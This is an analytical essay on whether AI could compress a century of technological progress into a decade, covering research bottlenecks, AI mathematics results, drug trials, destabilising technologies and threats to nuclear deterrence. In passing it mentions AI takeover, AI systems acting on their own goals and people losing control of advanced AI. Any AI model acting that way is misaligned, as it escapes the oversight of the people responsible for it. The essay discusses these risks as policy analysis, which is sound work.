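If *C* grows while *P* stays fixed, the initial jump in thinking has to be 80-fold instead of 21.5-fold, and the yearly growth afterwards has to be 57% instead of 40%. Over the decade, thinking then increases about 7,400-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse round this up to 10,000, which is still a thousandth of the increase in their cautious scenario. Even if the world's laboratories stayed at their present size, that scenario would give about 170 years of progress.

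This result is hard to believe because the formula lets thinking replace equipment without limit. Under the formula, a laboratory with the same instruments and a million times as much thinking would do 16,000 times as much research, even though more thinking could not make a particle accelerator produce 16,000 times as many collisions.

The opposite extreme is a project in which physical work takes 30% of the time and nothing can shorten it. Even if thinking were instant, the project would go only 3.3 times as fast, and a century of progress would take 30 years. Real research falls between these extremes, at a point that varies enormously by field.

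### When extra researchers stop helping

Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. A large population of AI researchers would start with the work they could do in parallel and eventually run out of it. After that, additional researchers would have almost nothing useful to do until the next result came in.

MacAskill and Moorhouse model this in a footnote, crediting the economist Phil Trammell with the point. They make the pace of progress proportional to the logarithm of research labour, so each tenfold increase in researchers adds a fixed amount to the pace, about 1.7 times the original rate. The table compares this rule with the original equation, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

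| Research labour | Pace under the original equation | Pace under the logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10× | 5.6× | 2.7× |
| 1,000× | 180× | 6.2× |
| 10 million× | 180,000× | 13× |

In this version, progress starts at 1.5% a year and rises to 19.6% a year in the cautious scenario. That is more than ten times the starting rate, but MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that it is close enough to tenfold that the case is no longer clear, especially since the rule leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

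The concession should arguably go further, because progress reaches 19.6% only at the end of the decade. If research labour grows steadily, the average pace over the decade is about seven times the original, which gives 70 years of progress instead of 100. The aggressive scenario would still give about 130. Cautious assumptions therefore no longer support the claim of "a century in a decade", though 70 years of progress in ten would also be extraordinary.

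### Can AI get around slow experiments?

MacAskill and Moorhouse's simplest reply is that the overall pace is an average across fields, so slow fields can't hold everything back. If a tenth of all fields moved a hundred times as fast and the rest didn't speed up, the average would still be about eleven times the old pace. They think mathematics, computer science, theoretical economics and simulation-heavy sciences could supply a century of progress even if medicine and particle physics stood still.

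The arithmetic is right, but the average can mislead. When a sector becomes much more productive and people don't want much more of what it makes, it shrinks as a share of the economy. Farming was a huge employer in the United States in 1900 and is now less than 1% of GDP. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge this problem in a footnote. A hundredfold improvement in mathematics might similarly become a tiny part of what people buy. Progress in theoretical economics also can't substitute for a cancer drug that a patient needs.

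MacAskill and Moorhouse argue more convincingly that AI would make each experiment more useful. If laboratory time were the bottleneck, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human work to choosing the best experiment and analysing the results. AI could also reanalyse old data or replace some experiments with simulations. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, has produced more than 200 million predicted structures. They estimate that laboratory methods would have needed 80 years to match what AlphaFold did in one year.

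AlphaFold also shows how much simulation depends on earlier laboratory work, because it learned from protein structures that scientists had spent decades measuring. Its predictions don't fully explain how a protein behaves in the body. Simulation works best where researchers have already collected good data, which is least likely for the most novel technologies.

High returns would also draw people and money into laboratories. AI could plan the work and direct human technicians, then give more of the work to robots as they improved. So *P* wouldn't stay fixed, though building laboratories takes longer than starting more copies of a program.

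MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that fixed delays would postpone, but not prevent, a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. If every new drug needs seven years of trials and ten times as many candidates enter trials this year, ten times as many will finish them seven years from now. This holds when experiments can run in parallel. But if an engineer needs ten rounds of testing, each round takes six months, and each design depends on the last result, testing will take five years however many AI researchers are involved.

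MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that a century of technological progress in a decade is more likely than not once AI matches human research labour. Their equation gives a large acceleration under a wide range of assumptions, but it models all technology as a single quantity with one set of returns to research. A safer prediction is that fields will speed up by very different amounts. Those that advance by reasoning or simulation should speed up before those that need slow or expensive experiments.

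### Mathematics moved first

Mathematics tests AI research most directly, because it needs no laboratory and a computer can check the answer. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of these results were full solutions and another 27% covered special cases. About 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language in which software checks every logical step. Only 21% were counterexamples, which are often easier to find by brute-force search.

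Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing on ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this cost $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, attempting all 4,000 problems cost between $400,000 and $4 million. The model made headway on fewer than one problem in ten, but a low success rate hardly matters at that price when software can check the proofs.

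In mid-2025, AI made headlines by winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. According to djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), AI has since become superhuman at solving open problems, and AI alone or people relying heavily on it have solved dozens within a few months. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed and arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

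Speeding up mathematics 50-fold would take about 180 times as much research labour under the original equation. Under the logarithmic rule it would take about 10^28 times as much, which nobody could supply. But that rule was meant for research that has to wait for experiments, so it probably overstates the labour needed in mathematics, where thousands of AI systems can each work on a different problem without waiting.

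### A faster algorithm that speeds up nothing yet

The same wave of results settled a question about multiplying square tables of numbers, one of the most common operations in computing. The method taught in school takes about n^3 multiplications for two tables with *n* rows and *n* columns. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81 operations, and by 2024 refinements had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. Many researchers expected it to eventually reach 2.

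In early October 2026, OpenAI published a proof that matrix multiplication could be done with an exponent of 2.25, or 9/4. Maier recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) that several mathematicians soon found their own proofs, and that some extended the result to more general number systems. The computer scientist Amir Shpilka wrote a guide for other researchers, *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026). On 24 November, OpenAI released a 111-page proof that no method can do better, so the exponent is exactly 9/4. It also formalised this value in Lean.

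Between 1969 and 2024 the exponent fell by an average of 0.008 a year. At that rate, the drop from 2.371 to 2.25 would have taken about 15 years, and it came after researchers had long been stuck near 2.37.

The November proof also showed that the exponent of matrix multiplication can't fall any further, however much anyone spends on research. The research equation leaves out such limits because it assumes that ideas get harder to find but never run out. Other technologies also have limits set by physics or logic, and faster research would reach them sooner.

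None of this makes computers faster today, because the exponent describes how the work grows as the tables become enormous. Maier expects no change to practical computing. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. But he has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all 372 papers could do new things with them, some of them useful. AI might also do that work itself.

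Faster discovery in mathematics therefore hasn't shown up in *A*, the level of technology, which measures what an economy can produce. This weakens the reply that fast fields can raise the average. Putting a theorem to use usually requires engineering, manufacturing and testing, which are slower. Codebreaking is the main exception, since anyone with a computer can use a new method as soon as someone writes it down.

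### Drugs still wait for trials

Drug development is close to the other end of the range. By October 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis treatment, is the closest to approval. The FDA is reviewing it and should decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

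Even zasocitinib is a disputed example of an AI-discovered drug. Nimbus, which discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations. AI can help find a target in the body, design a molecule or predict how it will behave, and there is no agreed standard for how much of this makes a drug "AI-discovered". Other candidates have already failed, including one in phase 1 trials and one in phase 2.

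The FDA's description of the trials, which AIAIAI.FYI summarises, shows where the time goes.

| Phase | People | Time | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: safety and dose | 20–100 | several months | about 70% |
| 2: signs that it works | up to several hundred | several months to 2 years | about 33% |
| 3: comparison at scale | 300–3,000 | 1–4 years | 25–30% |

Clinical trials alone can take from about two to nearly seven years, and only about 6% or 7% of the drugs that enter them get through all three phases. Even if an AI designed a perfect molecule in an afternoon, researchers would still have to wait to see whether patients got better or worse.

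Better predictions could raise the number of new drugs without making any trial shorter. If AI picked candidates so well that two thirds passed phase 2 instead of one third, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this kind of gain when experiments are scarce and thinking is abundant. Doubling the number of new drugs would help patients a great deal, but fitting a century of progress into a decade requires a tenfold acceleration.

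Some of the delay is procedural rather than biological. In 2020 the FDA held its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its phase 3 results. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests this may have been because the agency has to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance. Governments could shorten waits like that, but a study that tracks side effects over four years would still take four years.

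The lack of an approved AI-designed drug is so far only weak evidence against faster medical research. Any drug that reaches the FDA in 2026 began trials years earlier, so it was discovered without the AI systems of 2026. A rise in the share of AI-designed candidates that pass phase 2 would be a better early sign.

### Materials and the robot laboratory

Materials science lies between mathematics and medicine in how much real-world testing its results need. Software can propose new compounds and simulate their properties far faster than chemists can make them, and testing them doesn't require following patients for years. But a promising compound remains a candidate until a laboratory has made it, confirmed its structure and tested how it performs.

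In an early attempt to automate those steps, the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, ran for 17 days in 2023. Its operators reported that it made most of the several dozen inorganic compounds they had chosen as targets, but outside chemists disputed whether any of them were new. The robots had mixed and heated powders quickly enough, but the automated analysis of the products was much less reliable. Chemists often have to run more experiments to catch such mistakes, whereas mathematicians can use the proof checker Lean.

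General-purpose robots were still clumsy in 2025, when MacAskill and Moorhouse compared them to an extremely drunk person. They identify two obstacles, control and cost. Better AI should help directly with control, and cost usually falls as factories make more units. They expect humans to do much of the physical work at first, while AI designs the machines and manages the people who build them.

If that worked, the number of laboratories could grow along with the number of AI researchers using them, and *P* in the research equation would grow almost as easily as *C*. Materials science and engineering could then speed up much as mathematics has. Clinical trials would speed up less, because researchers would still have to wait for patients to respond to treatment.

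## Why several disruptive technologies could arrive rather than one

AI could speed up research in many fields, though unevenly. Some of the results could be destabilising technologies, which upset an arrangement that peace, security or self-government depends on. Nuclear weapons are the standard example. In a slow takeoff, several such technologies could arrive before superintelligence, the one that many people who worry about AI concentrate on.

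### What a slow takeoff leaves time for

AI research labour is general-purpose. A human physicist takes years to train and can't quickly move to cryptography, but an AI that is good at both can switch as soon as somebody gives it a different task. The chips that run it can also switch to other work, as they did when OpenAI restricted work on Astra. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that if AI drives broad technological progress, it would be surprising if the resulting problems were narrow.

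Different people would also use this labour for different purposes. A navy wants to find enemy submarines, a dictator wants to find disloyal officials, and an advertiser wants to change what people buy. Even if they all rented the same model, they would look for different inventions. Rivalry adds to the variety, because a government that can't copy an opponent's weapon may look for another way to counter it.

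A slow takeoff gives states time to use what they find. For several years, AI can help invent weapons, but nobody has a system that can stop everyone else from using theirs. In the hypothetical decade described earlier, a state tests its new weapon five years before superintelligence exists. Other states could build different weapons in those same five years.

In a fast takeoff, the first superintelligence, or whoever controlled it, could decide what happened to every later invention. Many new weapons and surveillance tools might still appear, but they would belong to an actor that was already dominant. People who expect a fast takeoff therefore often assume that developers will either align superintelligence with human goals or lose control for good.

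The Second World War is a partial precedent for a slow takeoff. Governments put an unusually large share of their scientists to work on military problems, and within six years they were using radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, electronic codebreaking machines and atomic bombs. Most did not upset the international order on their own. But the bomb and the missile later combined into a threat that neither had posed alone, so the number of new technologies matters as well as the power of each.

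### Twelve candidates

Suppose there are twelve candidate technologies, and each has an independent 10% chance of proving destabilising within a decade. The chance that none does is 0.9^12, or 28%, so the chance of at least one is 72%. The chance of exactly one is 12 × 0.1 × 0.9^11, or 38%, which leaves 34% for two or more. Two or more destabilising technologies are therefore more likely than none, even though each candidate is individually unlikely to be destabilising.

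The 10% figure is invented, and independence is a poor assumption, because faster AI research would make all twelve candidates more likely. Suppose instead that research has a 50% chance of speeding up greatly, and that each candidate has a 19% chance of success if it does and a 1% chance if it doesn't. Each candidate still has a 10% chance overall, and the expected number of successes is still 1.2, but the successes are now more likely to occur together.

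| Assumption | At least one | Two or more | Two or more, if any arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, 10% each | 72% | 34% | 48% |
| Even chance of a speed-up (19% each with it, 1% without) | 52% | 35% | 68% |
| One-in-four chance of a speed-up (37% each with it, 1% without) | 33% | 25% | 74% |

A shared cause of this kind always lowers the chance that at least one of the technologies arrives, because more of the successes fall in the same futures. It can raise or lower the chance that two or more arrive. But once one has arrived, others become much more likely, since its arrival is evidence that research has sped up. In a slow takeoff, research has already sped up. Given that, the numbers in the second row imply a 92% chance that at least one technology arrives and a 70% chance that two or more do.

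Faster progress also makes governments more likely to face several problems at once. Suppose that, on average, 1.2 destabilising technologies arrive per decade, at random times, and each takes five years to bring under control. At any given moment, there is about a 12% chance that two or more are not yet under control. If the same inventions were spread over a century, the chance would be about 0.2%. In this example, making progress ten times faster makes overlapping crises about 70 times as common, unless governments also learn to respond faster.

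One technology can also directly affect how likely others are to arrive. Atomically precise manufacturing, which would build objects molecule by molecule, could make many of the other weapons cheaper. But a war over the first new weapon might destroy the laboratories working on the rest.

### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than good policy. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology.

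The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom defines that condition by three features:

- states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law
- the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems
- people's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves

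Devastation means that at least 15% of the world's population dies, which would now be over 1.2 billion deaths, or that world output falls by more than half for over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

| Type of vulnerability | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery |
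| 2a | Powerful actors have strong reasons to use their destructive power | Whoever launches a nuclear attack first escapes retaliation |
| 2b | Many people each do slight damage that adds up to a disaster | The climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases |
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk of accidental disaster | A physics experiment converts the planet into strange matter |

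Real atomic bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. If a battery had been enough to make one, a few people in every country could have destroyed a city, and some of them would have. The danger in Type 1 depends on how easy the technology is to use and how much damage each use does. Civilisation might survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, but it probably wouldn't if the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release.

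Type 2a doesn't require destruction to become any easier. By the mid-1960s, both superpowers had a reasonably secure second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. Missile submarines were central to this because nobody could find them all. Bostrom imagines a technology that makes them easy to track. Each side might then strike first only because it feared the other was about to.

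The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 is a near-example of Type 0. American scientists calculated that it would release the energy of 6 megatons of TNT, and at most 8. It released 15 because they had overlooked how one form of lithium would react. Twelve years earlier, the physicist Edward Teller had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The calculations that ruled this out were correct, but Castle Bravo shows that capable people can get such calculations wrong.

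A remedy for one of these types can be useless against another. Better policing might stop a terrorist with an easily made bomb, but it won't stop a government that wants to strike first, and it could even make things worse. Bostrom argues that a general defence against Type 1 would require real-time surveillance of everyone, everywhere. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay written in reply, disputes that such surveillance is either necessary or sufficient. The surveillance would also threaten self-government, so a state that adopted it to deal with one destabilising technology might introduce another.

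The urn is a helpful analogy, but invention is less random than drawing balls because people choose what to research. The order of discovery also matters, since a vaccine that arrives before a pathogen can make the pathogen far less dangerous. Bostrom allows for this by describing vulnerabilities that close once protection becomes available. The case for expecting several destabilising technologies doesn't depend on there being a black ball, because a technology could bring down a democracy or set off a conventional war without coming close to killing 15% of humanity.

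### Two lists of dangers

MacAskill and Moorhouse have compiled one of the longest lists of what might come out of the urn. They call its entries "grand challenges", which are developments whose handling could change the expected value of the future by at least a tenth of a percent. Besides AI takeover and engineered pandemics, they name about a dozen technologies:

- **Weapons:** drone swarms, far larger nuclear arsenals, effective missile defence and atomically precise manufacturing
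- **Tools of control:** automated armies, AI surveillance, lie detection and ways to shape people's preferences
- **Tools of influence:** AI that is extremely good at persuasion, strategy or blackmail, and technology for making commitments nobody can break

Their list also includes problems that are not technologies, such as who may claim resources in space and whether AI systems deserve rights.

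In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sorts the dangers into five groups: AI systems acting on their own goals, people using AI to destroy, people using it to seize power, economic disruption, and indirect effects. Amodei gives more weight to the best-known risks, but he still expects a sequence of dangers. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he calls biology "by far the area I'm most worried about", because it could do so much damage and is so hard to defend against. In a later essay, he writes that biological risks may soon follow the cyber risks of the newest models, and that serious risks from autonomous AI may not be far behind.

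The two lists overlap most on weapons and on tools that help a small group take or keep power. This overlap is only modest evidence, because both lists come from people who have worked on AI risk for years and probably read much of the same literature. The lists differ partly because they have different purposes. Amodei runs a company whose products could soon create some of these dangers, while MacAskill and Moorhouse try to cover a century's worth of inventions.

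Both lists also leave room for surprises. Amodei's last group is partly for unknown unknowns, according to Brave New Coin's *The Black Seas of Infinity*. MacAskill and Moorhouse think most future technological developments might be ones nobody has imagined yet.

### How well such lists predict

Few people have tested long-range predictions systematically. Karnofsky describes one attempt in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. Arb Research, a small consultancy, scored predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, whom Karnofsky chose because they were famous for their stories rather than for being right. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction for predictions about technology and its effects. The results below cover only unambiguous predictions with a horizon of at least 30 years.

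| Writer | All predictions | Predictions Arb rated difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% of 52 correct | 48% of 21 correct |
| Clarke | 47% of 277 correct | 58% of 24 correct |
| Heinlein | 32% of 60 correct | 6% of 17 correct |

In 1964, Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would study documents and read books on their phone screens. He also expected ground vehicles to float a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky considers the overall record "fine", given that these were casual remarks by professional storytellers.

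Dan Luu, a programmer and blogger, was much harsher about the people in Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, finding that all of them had poor records. Luu checked a list of predictions by the inventor Ray Kurzweil that were supposedly 86% accurate and put their accuracy at 7%. The difference also shows that scores can depend heavily on who does the grading. Luu found better records among people who knew a subject deeply, but picked those people from memory, which could have biased the sample.

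A score of 44% wouldn't mean that 44% of the dangers on a list will materialise, because Arb scored mostly ordinary technologies, and a technology can arrive without destabilising anything. Hit rates also don't count omissions. A forecaster who made a single prediction in 1925, and got it right, would score 100% despite missing nuclear weapons, computers and genetic engineering. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that many of the last century's major developments were not close to foreseeable, and refer readers to Arb's work, but Arb did not measure how much the three writers missed.

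The history of the atomic bomb is better evidence on that point, because a leading expert failed to foresee one of the century's most important weapons only twelve years before it was used. In a speech in September 1933, the nuclear physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in a newspaper and soon thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In August 1945, atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

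In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a 1 in 30 chance that an unforeseen risk of human origin would destroy humanity's long-term potential within a hundred years. That equals his estimate for engineered pandemics and is about thirty times his estimate for nuclear war. These are personal judgements, and Ord warned that each could easily be wrong by a factor of three. Still, any sensible estimate of unforeseen risk should be well above zero, because a list of dangers written in 1925 would have missed most of the important ones.

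### Speculation and priorities

The lists are speculative. Nobody has built an insect-sized weapon for every person on Earth or a machine that assembles arbitrary objects molecule by molecule. But engineers have built flying robots the size of a bumblebee, and living cells assemble proteins with molecular machinery. These examples show that some of the technologies are possible in principle, but not that anyone could build them within a decade.

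The objection weakens the case for several technologies more than the case for one. If each of the twelve candidates had a 3% chance instead of 10%, the chance of at least one would fall from 72% to 31%, but the chance of two or more would fall from 34% to 5%. Adding twelve more candidates at 3% each, to represent unlisted inventions, raises these chances to 52% and 16%. The case for several technologies therefore depends heavily on how much AI raises the chance of each one.

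The best-known risks also probably carry most of the expected harm. Ord put the chance of a catastrophe from unaligned AI at 1 in 10, three times his figure for unforeseen risks. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which just over half of respondents saw at least a 10% chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would lead to human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Experts are far less concerned about anything on the lists of newer technologies.

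A new technology can do harm by making a familiar risk worse. A government that expects a new weapon to defeat its nuclear deterrent has a strong reason to rush its AI projects and skip safety tests. If this raised the risk of an AI takeover from 10% to 13%, the weapon would account for three percentage points of takeover risk, even if nobody fired it. The best-known risks should still receive most of the money and attention. The smaller risks need enough research to find out which could affect the larger ones, and many have received almost none.

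### Could one leader win anyway?

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all the others. An actor who gained one early in a slow takeoff could decide who used the later technologies, much as in a fast takeoff. Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that this could well happen.

Kokotajlo imagined a takeoff like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Since the Industrial Revolution, a technological lead of 30 years has plausibly been enough to dominate. At the faster pace, a lead of four months to three years should be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common today, so a company or country might only have to keep one for a few years.

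A few months later Kokotajlo found a serious mistake, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. A lead measured in time shrinks as progress speeds up. If the leader has 30 ideas that its rivals lack, and the rivals discover ten ideas a year, they are three years behind. If everyone speeds up tenfold, the rivals discover 100 a year and can close the gap in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 300 secret ideas. It is unlikely to build up that many if most of its progress comes from published discoveries that its rivals can also use.

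Kokotajlo now thinks that whenever many projects share in the progress, there is a strong automatic tendency against any of them gaining a decisive advantage. But a single company might do 30% of the strategically important research, which he thinks would probably be enough to gain one. Secrets might also last longer relative to the pace of research, because spying and leaks depend on people and may not speed up as much. Christiano accepts that a major country could get far enough ahead to win a war easily, but he doubts that a company could. Kokotajlo replies that a company wouldn't need to fight a government if it could take one over through lobbying and activism.

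This objection is more about who would control the new technologies than how many would arrive. A leader would probably gain its advantage by using several of them together, such as better weapons, surveillance and persuasion. If it succeeded, the main danger would shift from war between rivals to domination by one of them. The leader would also need time to pull ahead, and its rivals would have strong reasons to use their own inventions before then.

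### Leaving the rest to superintelligence

The most ambitious objection is that everything except alignment can wait, because a misaligned superintelligence will take over and make the other problems irrelevant, while an aligned one can solve them far better than people can today. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work should wait. For example, if AI will soon transform the search for new drugs, there is little point in spending much more on searching by hand.

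Waiting for more capable AI to solve a problem fails when the problem arrives first. For example, a group could use AI of intermediate ability to take over a country, and that group would then control any superintelligence built there later. Slow takeoffs make this kind of failure more likely because they leave years in which AI can create such problems but can't yet solve them.

Some opportunities also close early. Governments are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027. The last significant space treaty has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Negotiating treaties, electing leaders and training officials all take years, and superintelligence might not shorten that time much.

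The most interesting of these opportunities depends on nobody knowing who will win. Suppose the United States thinks it has an 80% chance of reaching superintelligence first, and China puts its own chance at 20%. China could accept a guaranteed 20% of the resulting power and resources instead of a 20% chance of getting everything. Its expected share would be the same, but it would no longer risk ending up with nothing. The United States could accept the other 80% for the same reason. They would need to agree before either of them wins, because the winner would have no reason to share.

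Early work can also determine who gets help from superintelligence and how soon. Procurement rules or concerns about secret data may prevent officials from using the best systems, and some officials may not trust the advice. Governments can start removing those obstacles now, without knowing which technologies will arrive. Detailed defences against a machine nobody has designed can more easily wait, as long as someone is watching for the first signs of it.

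## Weapons that could unsettle military deterrence

Nuclear deterrence may be the most important arrangement that a new technology could upset. If two rivals both have a second-strike capability, neither can gain by attacking first, because the victim could still destroy the attacker's cities. AI-assisted research could weaken deterrence by helping one side find, disable or shoot down the other's weapons.

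A country's security therefore depends mostly on how many of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, explained how countries protect these weapons in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. The United States spreads its weapons across hardened silos, submarines and bombers. Britain relies on submarines alone, while Russia and China also move missiles around on trucks.

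Even if AI made one country's economy many times larger, that country still couldn't safely invade a nuclear power that was able to retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon gives the example of North Korea in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous. Fearon compares conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker country can therefore win if it cares more about the outcome.

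### Twelve submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest nuclear weapons to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies mostly have to listen for them, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other. AI could combine many faint clues, such as sounds, the magnetic disturbance from a steel hull and the slight wake on the surface. Underwater drones could then follow each submarine.

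The US Navy set a partial precedent from the 1960s to the 1980s, when it was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. But an attacker has to destroy all of a country's submarines at about the same time. If twelve are at sea, and the attacker finds and destroys each with independent probability *p*, the chance of destroying them all is *p*^12.

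| Chance of destroying each submarine | Chance of destroying all twelve | Average number that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02% | 6 |
| 0.8 | 7% | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 28% | 1.2 |
| 0.95 | 54% | 0.6 |
| 0.99 | 89% | 0.12 |

If an attacker has a 50% chance of destroying each of twelve submarines, and the outcomes are independent, it will destroy all twelve about once in 4,000 attempts. Even with a 95% chance against each, there is a 46% chance that at least one survives, and Winter-Levy says a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. To be 99% sure of destroying all twelve, the attacker would need a 99.92% chance against each one.

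The table also shows that this protection could disappear quickly. Raising the attacker's chance of destroying each submarine from 0.8 to 0.95 makes it about eight times as likely to destroy all twelve. The defender could respond by building more submarines. If it had 24 at sea instead of twelve, an attacker with a 0.95 chance against each would destroy them all only 29% of the time.

The chances of destroying each submarine are probably not independent, because one new sensor might reveal them all and one countermeasure might hide them all. Suppose a detection method has a 95% chance of working perfectly and a 5% chance of failing completely. The attacker still has a 95% chance of destroying any given submarine, but now also has a 95% chance of destroying all twelve. A government would find it very hard to know beforehand whether its method would fail.

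### Missiles on trucks

Crews hide mobile launchers under nets and bridges and in tunnels, and move them at night or under cloud. A launcher that drives at 60 km/h could be up to 30 km away half an hour after a satellite photographs it, which leaves about 2,800 square kilometres to search. If satellites pass every five minutes, the area shrinks to about 79 square kilometres. AI can help with the search by checking far more images than human analysts have time for.

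Some countermeasures are simple. A launcher that drives twice as fast could be anywhere in an area four times as large. Decoy trucks give the attacker more targets to follow, and nets over roads make it harder to tell which trucks are real.

A disarming attack also has to succeed against every kind of weapon. If the country with twelve submarines also had 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each one, it would have only a 37% chance of destroying them all. With a 54% chance of destroying all the submarines, its chance of destroying both forces would be about 20%, before counting silos and bombers.

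### Shooting down what is left

An effective missile defence could make up for an incomplete first strike. If a country launched 300 missiles, a defence that stops 90% of them would let about 30 through. But if a first strike had left the country with only ten missiles, the same defence would have a 35% chance of stopping them all. Modest advances in finding weapons and in intercepting them could therefore be much more dangerous together than separately.

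Intercepting long-range missiles is still extremely difficult. They travel at about 20 times the speed of sound, arrive in less than half an hour, and can release decoys that look like warheads. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. AI could improve tracking and help design cheaper interceptors, but attackers can usually add decoys more cheaply than defenders can add interceptors. Attackers could also build more warheads, especially if AI greatly speeds up industrial growth.

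An attacker could instead try to block the order to retaliate. The American command system has more than 150 parts, including warning satellites, radars and communication links. AI-assisted hacking might delay a response long enough for the attacker to find more of the defender's weapons. But nobody can safely test such an attack on the real system, because the defender might think a nuclear war had begun.

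Nuclear powers have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry sealed letters in which the prime minister may order the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system meant to trigger retaliation if an attack wiped out the leadership.

More preparations of this kind could discourage an attack but make an accidental war more likely. A government that fears losing contact with its forces might let junior officers launch missiles, or rely more on automatic systems. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* points out that the principle of keeping a "human in the loop" has no agreed definitions or enforcement.

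### Can weapons stay hidden?

Fearon thinks countries will keep their ability to retaliate even against a rival with superintelligence. A disarming attack would need thousands of steps to go right on the first attempt, without a realistic rehearsal. Commanders can choose patrol routes at random, and a submarine could patrol a large lake such as Superior or Baikal, out of reach of enemy navies. If missile defence became nearly perfect, a country could smuggle bombs across the border or deliver them underwater. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range.

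Fearon discusses a stronger claim by Edward Geist of RAND that it may be impossible for any computer, however advanced, to combine all the necessary sensor data, because the data are incomplete and the problem is too complex. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far, but agrees that the problem is very hard.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues the opposite. Weapons have stayed safe mainly because finding and intercepting them costs too much, according to the paper, and AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. A defender can't keep up if an interceptor costs $10 million and a missile costs $1 million, but would gain the advantage if AI lowered the interceptor's price to $100,000. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford thousands of interceptors in orbit, along with radar and laser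 satellites that search the oceans.

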